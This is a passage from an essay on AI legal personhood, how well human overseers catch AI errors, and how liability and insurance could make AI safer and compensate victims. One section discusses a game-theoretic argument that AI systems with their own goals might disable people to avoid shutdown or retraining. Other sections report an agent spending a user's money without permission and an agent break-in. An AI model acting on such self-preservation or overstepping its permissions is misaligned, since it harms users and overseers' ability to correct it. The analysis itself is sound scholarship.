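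Yampolskiy (2018) describes an argument by Shawn Bayern, a law professor, that anyone in the United States can already confer legal personhood on a computer system without a new statute. Someone forms a limited liability company, writes rules that make it do whatever a program decides, and then leaves the company. The company is the legal person, but the program runs it. The arrangement may not last, because many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days.

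An artificial person may also have too little money to pay what it owes. The International Tin Council, which governments set up to steady the price of tin, was a legal person in English law. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and in 1989 the House of Lords held that the governments did not have to pay its debts. The governments later paid part of the debts in a settlement.

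Supporters of AI personhood usually reply that the law could require capital or insurance. That would help if the minimum were high enough, which it was not for the taxis. But a legislature can make the clinic buy the same policy without making the software a person. Compulsory insurance therefore addresses the worry about unpaid victims and removes much of the reason for AI personhood.

The last difficulty is that AI systems don't feel punishment. Companies don't either, but a fine costs shareholders money, and managers may lose their jobs or go to prison. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, wants AI agents to hold digital assets and trade with one another, yet accepts that nobody can fine or imprison them in any meaningful way. Xu would rely instead on reputation, with a permanent public record of each agent's conduct that the agent could pledge as security for a loan. But a bad record does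 not compensate victims, and because agents in Xu's scheme issue their own identities, one with a bad record might start again under another name.

### Who would pay for the missed referral

If the clinic's system were a legal person, the patient would sue the system. If it had €1,000,000 of insurance, it could pay for the patient's whole €1,000,000 loss. If it had only €100,000 of its own and no insurance, the patient would be left €900,000 short, unless they could also sue the clinic or the software company. Either way, the system's money would come from the clinic or the software company, because one of them would have to fund it or pay its premiums. The legislature would still have to decide whether the patient must show that the system fell below some standard in sorting the referral, or only that it caused the harm.

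### Rights that give AI systems a reason to cooperate

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend AI rights for a different reason, which is to reduce the risk of conflict between people and capable AI systems that pursue their own goals. People are currently free to switch off or retrain such a system whenever they like, which gives the system a reason to disable them first. People who expect this have a reason to act even sooner.

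Some invented figures show the problem. In each pair, the first number is how well people do and the second is how well the AI system does.

| | AI system leaves people alone | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave it alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

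Salib and Goldstein would let such systems own property, make contracts and sue over basic wrongs. People and AI systems could then trade for years. If trade raised the value of peace to 6 for each side, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner, which would still bring only 4. However, a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, so peace also requires trust. Enforceable contracts could provide some trust, because the systems would not have to rely on people's goodwill to be paid.

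This argument answers the point about punishment better than Solum's does, because a system that needs money for its goals has a reason to avoid fines. The system need not be conscious, but it must have lasting goals that trade can serve, and people must have something worth buying. If the system could get more than 6 by seizing everything, contracts would not stop it, and any property it had accumulated would make it more dangerous. The argument also has little to do with compensation. The clinic's software has no use for a bank account, and giving it one would not make it sort referrals more carefully.

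### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors propose giving AI agents legal duties without rights. They argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break important laws, such as the criminal law, even when the user orders it. A human employee may refuse to commit a crime for fear of prison, but an agent not designed this way might carry out any order. Most enforcement would target people, for example through a rule that a government may use only agents that reliably obey the law.

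Such duties would remove the main obstacle to vicarious liability. If an agent had a duty to stay out of other people's computers, breaking in would be a wrong, and a court could hold its deployer liable for it. The deployer would pay, so the agent would need no money. On Gray's definition, anything with duties is a person, but on Kurki's, an agent with only duties probably is not. Liebman mentions an ugly precedent for this halfway status. American law generally denied that enslaved people were persons but still punished them for crimes. The comparison would become serious if AI systems could suffer.

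Mukherjee and Chang would not even give AI systems duties. Their method, which they call "operational agency", uses a system's features as evidence about the people behind it and would apply to civil claims as well as crimes. They would also draw a graph of how developers, deployers, users and AI systems had influenced one another, to help a court divide the blame. Suppose the clinic's software calculated how doubtful each decision was but never showed this to the nurse. The graph would attribute this to the software company if it had designed the software that way, or to the clinic if it had switched the warning off to save time. A company with good safeguards could use the same kind of evidence in its defence.

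Mukherjee and Chang cite Roman law as an early example of liability without personhood. A Roman slave was not a legal person but could do business with a fund called the *peculium*. If the slave had acted on the master's orders, the master owed the whole debt. Otherwise creditors could generally claim only up to the value of the fund. A similar rule for AI agents would guarantee victims some money, but it would also protect deployers whose agents cause more harm than the fund can cover.

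### American states that rule it out

Several American states rejected AI personhood before anyone there had seriously tried to introduce it. Idaho was the first, in 2022. Liebman recounts that the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned legislators about trees that own themselves and a brothel staffed by robots. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and inanimate objects, which might have included humans and companies, so a second draft exempted both. Utah followed in 2024 with a ban that covers AI, plants, bodies of water and the weather. In May 2025 a Utah judge dismissed a challenge to the ban without deciding whether it was constitutional.

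Tennessee joined them in April 2026. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the state's code now excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person". Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, including attempts to run chatbots for public office in Wyoming and abroad. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* lists North Dakota as another state with a ban, but Liebman explains that legislators there removed the ban and passed only a general definition of "person".

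Other bills have made less progress. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 to 2, according to LexBlog. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would". The bill cleared a Senate committee, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after 21 April. By June, Maynard was talking about reviving some of his ideas in new bills, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). A Missouri bill passed a second House committee in the spring, LexBlog (2026) reports. Ohio's bill was still in a House committee in April, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469*, and will lapse at the end of the year if it does not pass.

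These laws do not determine who pays when an AI system causes harm, and they leave claims against developers, deployers and users unchanged. Utah's might hinder the halfway proposals because it defines legal personhood as a person's "legal rights and obligations". A court there might be unsure whether it may recognise an AI agent's duties if the agent has no rights. Idaho's law protects the status of companies, so a company run by a program could still be a legal person there. Ohio's bill would go further. LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025) notes that it would make it illegal to marry an AI system and forbid organisations to appoint one as a manager.

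## Do human overseers catch the errors they answer for?

If an AI system cannot be a legal person, people have to answer for what it does, and the overseer is often the nearest person. Holding overseers responsible makes sense only if they can notice the system's mistakes and act on them. Otherwise they protect nobody, and it is unfair to blame them for the harm. Critics of human oversight think most overseers cannot catch or act on these mistakes. Its defenders blame employers and software companies for giving overseers bad tools and too little time, and think both could do better.

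### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. First, the overseer needs the power to change what the system does or its effects, which they lack if the stop button is broken. Second, they must know enough to see that something is going wrong and what would help. Third, they need self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars may lack this if the job is so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention. Fourth, they must want to reduce the risk.

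In this account, moral responsibility also requires power, knowledge and self-control, so an overseer who lacks any of them is both ineffective and the wrong person to blame. The clinic's nurse can reject a decision and presumably wants patients treated in time. But 72 seconds is very little time to understand a referral, and eight hours of nearly identical approvals would strain anyone's attention.

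The account is less helpful in borderline cases, because all four conditions are matters of degree and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough. They also warn that holding overseers accountable can backfire. People who expect to explain their decisions may check more carefully, but if they must file a report each time they overrule the system, they may let a doubtful decision through.

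Overseers seem to notice when they have no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which a drone crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. The result fits what Sterz and colleagues would expect, although feeling less responsible does not prove that someone is less responsible.

### Doctors and nurses

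In the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results do not show how often radiologists make mistakes at work, because the suggestions did not come from a real AI system, and a product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably not stay on the market.

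Later experiments have used real AI systems. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. The physicians had 12.5 minutes per case, roughly ten times as long as the clinic's nurse, so extra time may not be enough to prevent such mistakes.

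Part of the gap, however, arises because the physicians who received bad advice also missed out on good advice. Researchers at Ohio State University avoided this problem by including cases without AI when they asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to rate how worried they were about ten past intensive-care patients. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an essay by the researchers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance was measured by how well participants told emergencies from other cases, so a fall of more than 100% means that they worried more about the patients who were not emergencies.

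Some participants also saw notes pointing to the relevant data, but these made little difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) explains that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. This study is the closest to the clinic case because participants had to recognise urgent patients, though most were still students.

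Doctors may rely on AI less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which researchers checked whether specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments. They tried to identify from the specialists' notes which ones had received the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the specialists would have caught a serious mistake, because the comparison did not test how they responded to one.

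### Recruiters and bankers

Overseers can also trust a system too little. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and decide how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending to them, and earned more if the chosen person had done well.

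About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received recommendations from a system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate, but they were as likely to follow its advice as the second group was to follow the fair system's. Professionals without AI somewhat preferred women, those with the fair system showed no gender preference, and those with the discriminatory system preferred men.

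Even when the system's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The professionals often overruled the AI, but their decisions did not remove its discrimination. In interviews, 13 of them said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and participants asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a recommendation.

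Average earnings were only about €4 to €6, and nobody was really hired. A recruiter with a career to protect might be more careful, or might follow the employer's system more closely. The Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern in 2024, combining the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Working together tended to improve on both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. A nurse may therefore add less as the clinic's system improves. But these are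 averages over whole tasks, and a person who lowers the average slightly could still be worth having if they catch a mistake that would kill someone. The recent medical experiments are more useful here because they measure what happens when the AI is wrong.

### People who supervise AI agents

Mistakes in an AI agent's work are easy to miss because the work arrives finished, looks right and may have passed some tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had warned all participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

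Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. The share they fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after they had seen how they did. They usually didn't suspect the 43 defects they missed, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but often the wrong kind. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect and failed to recognise it. A log of the nurse's clicks would similarly be poor evidence that the nurse had checked the right thing.

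An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this result needs repeating.

Better displays do not necessarily make overseers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people looking for errors in an agent's work. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' mistakes by reviewing the results, and need to supervise agents while they work. Supervising this way would let someone prevent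 an irreversible action, but it means watching for much longer.

### How many mistakes the nurse would miss

Suppose the clinic's system sorts 1% of referrals wrongly, counting mistakes in both directions, and the nurse catches 30% of those mistakes, slightly more than the programmers did in their first round. The number that get through in a shift of 400 decisions is

400 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.3) = 2.8.

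About three wrong decisions therefore leave the clinic each day with the nurse's approval. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that none gets through is 0.993⁴⁰⁰, or about 6%, so even a nurse who does this well will approve at least one wrong decision on about 94% of shifts. Most of these decisions will do no lasting harm, and luck largely determines which one leads to a claim for €1,000,000. The claim is therefore poor evidence that this nurse was less careful than the others.

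The calculation leaves out mistakes that the nurse adds. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, starts with a similar formula, multiplying the system's error rate by how often people follow it, and then accounts for mistakes people make when they overrule it. The clinic's system gets 396 of its 400 decisions right. If the nurse wrongly overrules one in 330 of these, that adds 1.2 mistakes per shift, as many as the nurse catches. The nurse's review may still be worthwhile if it mainly moves patients from routine to urgent, since an unnecessary early appointment usually does less harm than a late one.

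Overseers also have difficulty staying attentive, because the system makes a mistake only about once every two hours, with roughly a hundred correct decisions in between. In the coding experiment, a single correct task may have been enough to make people less careful.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the collision.

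Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her previous movements. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second because Uber wanted to avoid unnecessary emergency braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car was driving itself.

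The board nevertheless gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency had contributed to the crash. Uber had reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one and rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown drivers looking away.

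In March 2019 the prosecutor who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* notes that Uber had reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family.

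Vasquez is an imperfect example of a blameless overseer. A television programme was streaming on her phone, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was looking at work messages. She had one task and could see the road, whereas the clinic's nurse has to judge a new patient every 72 seconds. But a person watching a mostly reliable car night after night would predictably stop paying attention, and Uber could have kept the second crew member or watched the recordings. Under Sterz and colleagues' account, an overseer and a company can both be responsible for the same harm, but the criminal courts convicted only Vasquez.

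### Overseers who absorb the blame

Madeleine Elish, an American anthropologist, calls people in Vasquez's position "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the Air France jet that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled pilots mishandled the plane until it stalled. Automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that height. Htin describes a similar problem for social workers who use software to assess families. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child comes to harm, but also blame them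 for following it if it discriminates.

A rule that makes companies compensate victims doesn't get rid of moral crumple zones, because the human operator can still be blamed when the company pays. Uber settled with the family, for example, but Vasquez was still blamed.

Overseers may also have had too little time in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, though reviewers may have had longer for each target if many worked at once. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence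 that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. It is therefore not established that AI caused the mistake, or that a reviewer could have caught it.

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight of the algorithms governments use. Some restrict fully automated decisions, and others require that officials keep their discretion. Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to use flawed systems. An agency that buys an unreliable system can reassure the public that an official checks every result. Green would require agencies to show, before using a system, that it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and would then let the public review their case.

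The experiments support Green's claim about people's abilities fairly well. It is harder to test whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems, because we would need to know which systems agencies would have rejected without those rules. They plausibly did so in the clinic case, where the director might not have dared to let the software sort referrals alone, and the nurse's approval makes it look as if the software never sorted them alone.

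### Better tools and more staff

Defenders of oversight can accept most of this evidence and still reject the conclusion, because overseers who get 72 seconds per case may do better under better conditions. Sterz and colleagues point to training, well-designed jobs, less time pressure and selecting which cases overseers review as ways to make them more effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers need to find their work meaningful and to master it. Htin would find a deployer negligent if it had someone oversee a system that wasn't designed around what people can do.

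Every row below except the first uses an invented catch rate to show what such changes might achieve if the system still makes four mistakes in 400 referrals.

| Arrangement | Assumption | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One nurse, 72 seconds each | Catches 30% | 2.8 |
| Four nurses, 4.8 minutes each | Each catches 60% | 1.6 |
| One nurse, good warnings on 40 referrals | The 40 contain 70% of the mistakes | 1.7 |
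| One nurse, poor warnings on 40 referrals | The 40 contain 20% of the mistakes | 2.9 |
| Two nurses check every referral separately | Each catches 30%, independently | 2.0 |

In the rows with warnings, the nurse spends half the shift on the 40 doubtful referrals and catches 75% of the mistakes there, but only 15% in the other 360.

Three extra nurses at €40 an hour would cost €960 a day and prevent 1.2 mistakes, or €800 per mistake prevented. That is worth paying if more than one mistake in 1,250 leads to a loss of €1,000,000. It is uncertain, though, whether the nurses would catch 60% of mistakes. In the coding experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but part of the difference may be the time spent repairing the defect. The physicians in Pakistan also made many mistakes despite having plenty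 of time.

The evidence for warnings is better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians received six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was in general and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The improvement was modest, and the trial did not separate the effect of the lights from that of the general information.

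As the table shows, poor warnings can be slightly worse than none, because they draw attention away from the referrals that contain most of the mistakes. Too many warnings also tire people. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, tiredness from constant alerts was the factor most strongly associated with intending to override them. About 27% of the nurses tended to trust AI too much and 32% resisted it, so a single warning system would have to work for people with opposite habits. The survey measured what nurses said they would do, which may differ from what they do on a ward.

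A second reader helps only if the two readers miss different things. Two nurses who both start from the system's answer will often be misled in the same way, and the second may check less carefully after seeing that the first has approved. Even if readers were fully independent and each caught 30% of mistakes, it would take four to bring missed mistakes below one per shift. Htin suggests that judges give their own reasoning before they see a computer's risk score. The clinic could likewise ask the nurse to sort each referral before seeing the system's answer. Sterz and colleagues mention evidence that this partly counters the influence of the system's suggestion but makes people like the system less. Sorting referrals first would also use up much of the time the clinic hoped to save.

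The other reader can be an AI agent. In three X-ray experiments, a scientist worked with a team of AI agents, and 59% to 68% of corrections involved at least two participants, according to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026). In 8% to 18% of all corrections, the human caught an error that someone else had introduced. These figures cover only errors that somebody noticed, so the share of all errors that the team caught is unknown.

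The most encouraging result comes from a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women. Software rated the risk in each mammogram, sending most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. This found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists without AI, with 44% fewer readings. The trial shows that people and AI can do better together in a carefully designed process, but it doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the software's mistakes, which is what matters if they are to be held responsible for those mistakes.

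General training in AI did not protect the physicians in Pakistan, but practice with real failures may work better. Htin cites the Sriwijaya Air crash of 2021, in which the pilots failed for several minutes to notice a fault in the automatic throttle, and wants operators to rehearse such failures. People in the coding experiment improved from 27.8% to 51.4% after seeing their own results. This gives some support to the idea, although part of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks.

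### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. A clinic could easily collect better evidence by recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. Comparing the three shows how often the AI led the clinician to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and how often it led them to correct a mistake.

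The clinic would still need to know which decisions were right. The invented referrals that could test for meaningful human control would help with this too. If the clinic added five that the system had sorted wrongly to each shift, the nurse would have seen 100 after 20 shifts, enough to estimate the share of errors the nurse catches to within about nine percentage points. The clinic could then randomly assign nurses to different arrangements, such as having more time, receiving warnings or sorting the referrals before seeing the system's answer.

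So far, most of the improvements have been real but too small to make overseers reliable. The defenders would be right if clinics could affordably raise catch rates to 80% or 90%, and a clinic that kept its nurses at 72 seconds would then have little excuse. If rates stayed near 30% whatever clinics tried, the critics would be right, and lawmakers should stop treating a nurse's approval as a safeguard. The answer may also differ between jobs. HIIG, a German research institute, found in a study of lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases, and a bank can usually spend an extra day on those, but nobody could do that with thousands of agents working at once.

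The tests would have to continue for months. Overseers who know an experiment is under way are likely to be more careful, but patients depend on how well the nurse checks a referral at the end of an ordinary shift, after weeks in which the system has seemed right.

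## Does liability make AI safer and get victims paid?

If the nurse misses most of the system's mistakes, patients have to rely on the clinic and the software company to prevent them, and on somebody to pay for the injuries they fail to prevent. Supporters of liability expect it to help with both prevention and compensation. Whether it does depends largely on how often injured people actually get money, because liability gives companies little reason to be careful if nobody brings claims.

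### From the missed referral to a payment

The patient first has to realise that something went wrong. Researchers at Harvard reviewed about 30,000 New York hospital records from 1984 and found 280 patients whom careless treatment had injured. Only eight of them had filed a malpractice claim. The clinic's patient would have even less reason to be suspicious, because a letter offering a late appointment looks the same whether or not the referral was urgent, and it may not mention that software did the sorting.

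A patient who does find out needs the system's records. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the clinic will have to keep its logs for at least six months, but a disease may take longer than that to appear. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the July break-in. Patients can also ask a clinic to preserve its records, but usually only after a bad diagnosis has led them to see a lawyer. The EU's new disclosure rules help only people who can already show that their claim is plausible.

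Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault without looking inside the system, for example when a self-driving car runs a red light. One missed referral is weaker evidence of fault.

The patient must also prove that the delay caused the harm. In 2005 the House of Lords rejected a claim by a man whose doctor had wrongly told him that a lump was harmless. The nine-month delay had reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. Since his chance was below 50% even before the delay, he could not show that he would probably have recovered without it. Some American states would have compensated him for the chance he lost.

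Lawsuits are slow and expensive. David Studdert and colleagues examined 1,452 American malpractice claims in 2006 and found that they took five years on average from injury to resolution. Lawyers, experts and courts cost 54 cents for every dollar of compensation. A patient who loses €1,000,000 can probably still find a lawyer, but most people with small losses cannot. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission, as ARI recounts. Nobody would sue over that alone, but an agent that did it to a million people would cost them $31 million.

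Suppose a victim has an 80% chance of clearing each of six obstacles: noticing the harm, identifying the system, obtaining the records, proving causation, affording the case and collecting the money. If the obstacles are independent, the chance of clearing all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A company that causes €1,000,000 of harm would therefore pay about €262,000 on average. Courts would have to award nearly four times the loss to give the company the same incentive to prevent harm as if it always had to pay.

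### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to safety. Suppose a developer has €1 billion in assets and its system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing €10 billion of harm. The expected harm is €10 million, but the developer can pay only €1 billion of any judgment, so it expects to pay just €1 million. In general, a company with assets *A* that has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L* expects to pay

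*p* × min(*L*, *A*),

where min(*L*, *A*) is whichever of the two is smaller.

Suppose a precaution costs €2 million and halves the chance of the accident. It reduces the expected harm by €5 million but the developer's expected payment by only €500,000, so a developer that considers only its own costs will skip it. Such a developer also gains nothing from a precaution that reduces the harm from €10 billion to €2 billion, because it would go bankrupt either way. Many AI safeguards limit the size of the harm in this way. For example, a quick way to shut down every copy of an agent after its first break-in may prevent a thousand more.

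Shavell found that the problem is often less serious under negligence than under strict liability. If the precaution that halves the chance costs €800,000, a court would expect the developer to take it, because it is worth €5 million. Under negligence, a developer that takes it owes nothing.

| Rule | Expects to pay without the precaution | Expects to pay with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | €1,000,000 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
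| Negligence | €1,000,000 | €0 | €1,000,000 |

The developer will therefore spend the €800,000 under negligence but not under strict liability. This is a problem for proposals to make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, because developers could not pay for those harms. However, the result assumes that the court knows about the precaution and can tell whether the developer took it. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) disputes the usual view that negligence copes better with insolvency. It also distinguishes insolvency from victims' reluctance to sue, which makes payment less likely without limiting how much a company may have to pay.

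Some companies deliberately hold few assets so that they can't be made to pay large damages. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI company could similarly run its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

### Insurance, minimum capital and shared funds

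Insurance could cover harm that a company cannot pay for, but such a company has little reason to buy it. A policy covering the full €10 billion would cost the developer at least €10 million, nine-tenths of which would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

A government could make insurance compulsory. The premium would make the developer consider the full €10 million before releasing the system. If the insurer could check the developer's precautions and charge less for better ones, the developer would also have a reason to take them. If the insurer could not check, the developer might take less care than it would without insurance, because its own €1 billion would no longer be at risk. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) reaches the same conclusion in both cases.

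Another option is to require developers to hold a minimum amount of capital. A €10 billion minimum would ensure that they could pay, but it would leave development to a few very large companies and shut out a careful smaller one that could easily afford the €10 million expected loss. But there is good evidence that financial requirements can make small companies safer. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that when Texas began to require oil and gas producers to post bonds in the early 2000s, small producers' environmental records improved substantially. They also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

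Compensation funds pay victims without deciding who was at fault. ARI calls them the "net" and expects them to pay faster than lawsuits. The United States has such a fund for people injured by common vaccines. It is financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and it presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time. A similar list for AI would be hard to write because the injuries have so little in common. Without one, the clinic's patient would still have to show that the delay caused the harm. And if every developer paid the same levy, taking more care would not reduce what a developer owed.

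The American nuclear industry combines insurance with a shared fund. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the industry must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Operators are not liable for anything above that total, so victims or taxpayers would bear the rest unless Congress raised more money.

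Operators who may have to pay for one another's accidents have a reason to watch one another, and the American nuclear industry has run its own inspection body since 1979. AI labs could do the same, but they compete more fiercely than power stations and would be reluctant to show rivals their systems. Leading labs are also far fewer than reactors, so each would have to promise to pay much more. If the cap on each lab's payment were high enough to matter, the payment could bankrupt a lab that had done nothing wrong.

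### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, while they can still afford to. When a smaller accident reveals that a developer has been running a much larger risk, courts would add punitive damages.

In the earlier example, the developer's expected payment falls €9 million short of the victims' expected losses. Suppose the same failings have a 1-in-50 chance of causing a minor accident first. If a court then awards €450 million in punitive damages, the developer's expected payment rises by €450 million ÷ 50, or €9 million, which makes up the shortfall. A developer with €1 billion could pay that award.

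A court would have to estimate the chances of both the accident and the catastrophe, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. A €450 million award after a €1 million accident would be 450 times the compensation. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, and many other countries do not award them at all. A legislature could change some of these rules but not the Supreme Court's limit, which rests on the Constitution.

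Nobody can claim damages for an accident that almost happened. In December 2021, a mother in Colorado overheard Amazon's Alexa suggest that her child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. The child was unhurt, so there was no case in which a court could award punitive damages. Weil's proposal works only if a dangerous system first causes a minor injury. It could also encourage developers to hide such accidents unless the law required them to report them.

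### What insurers will cover

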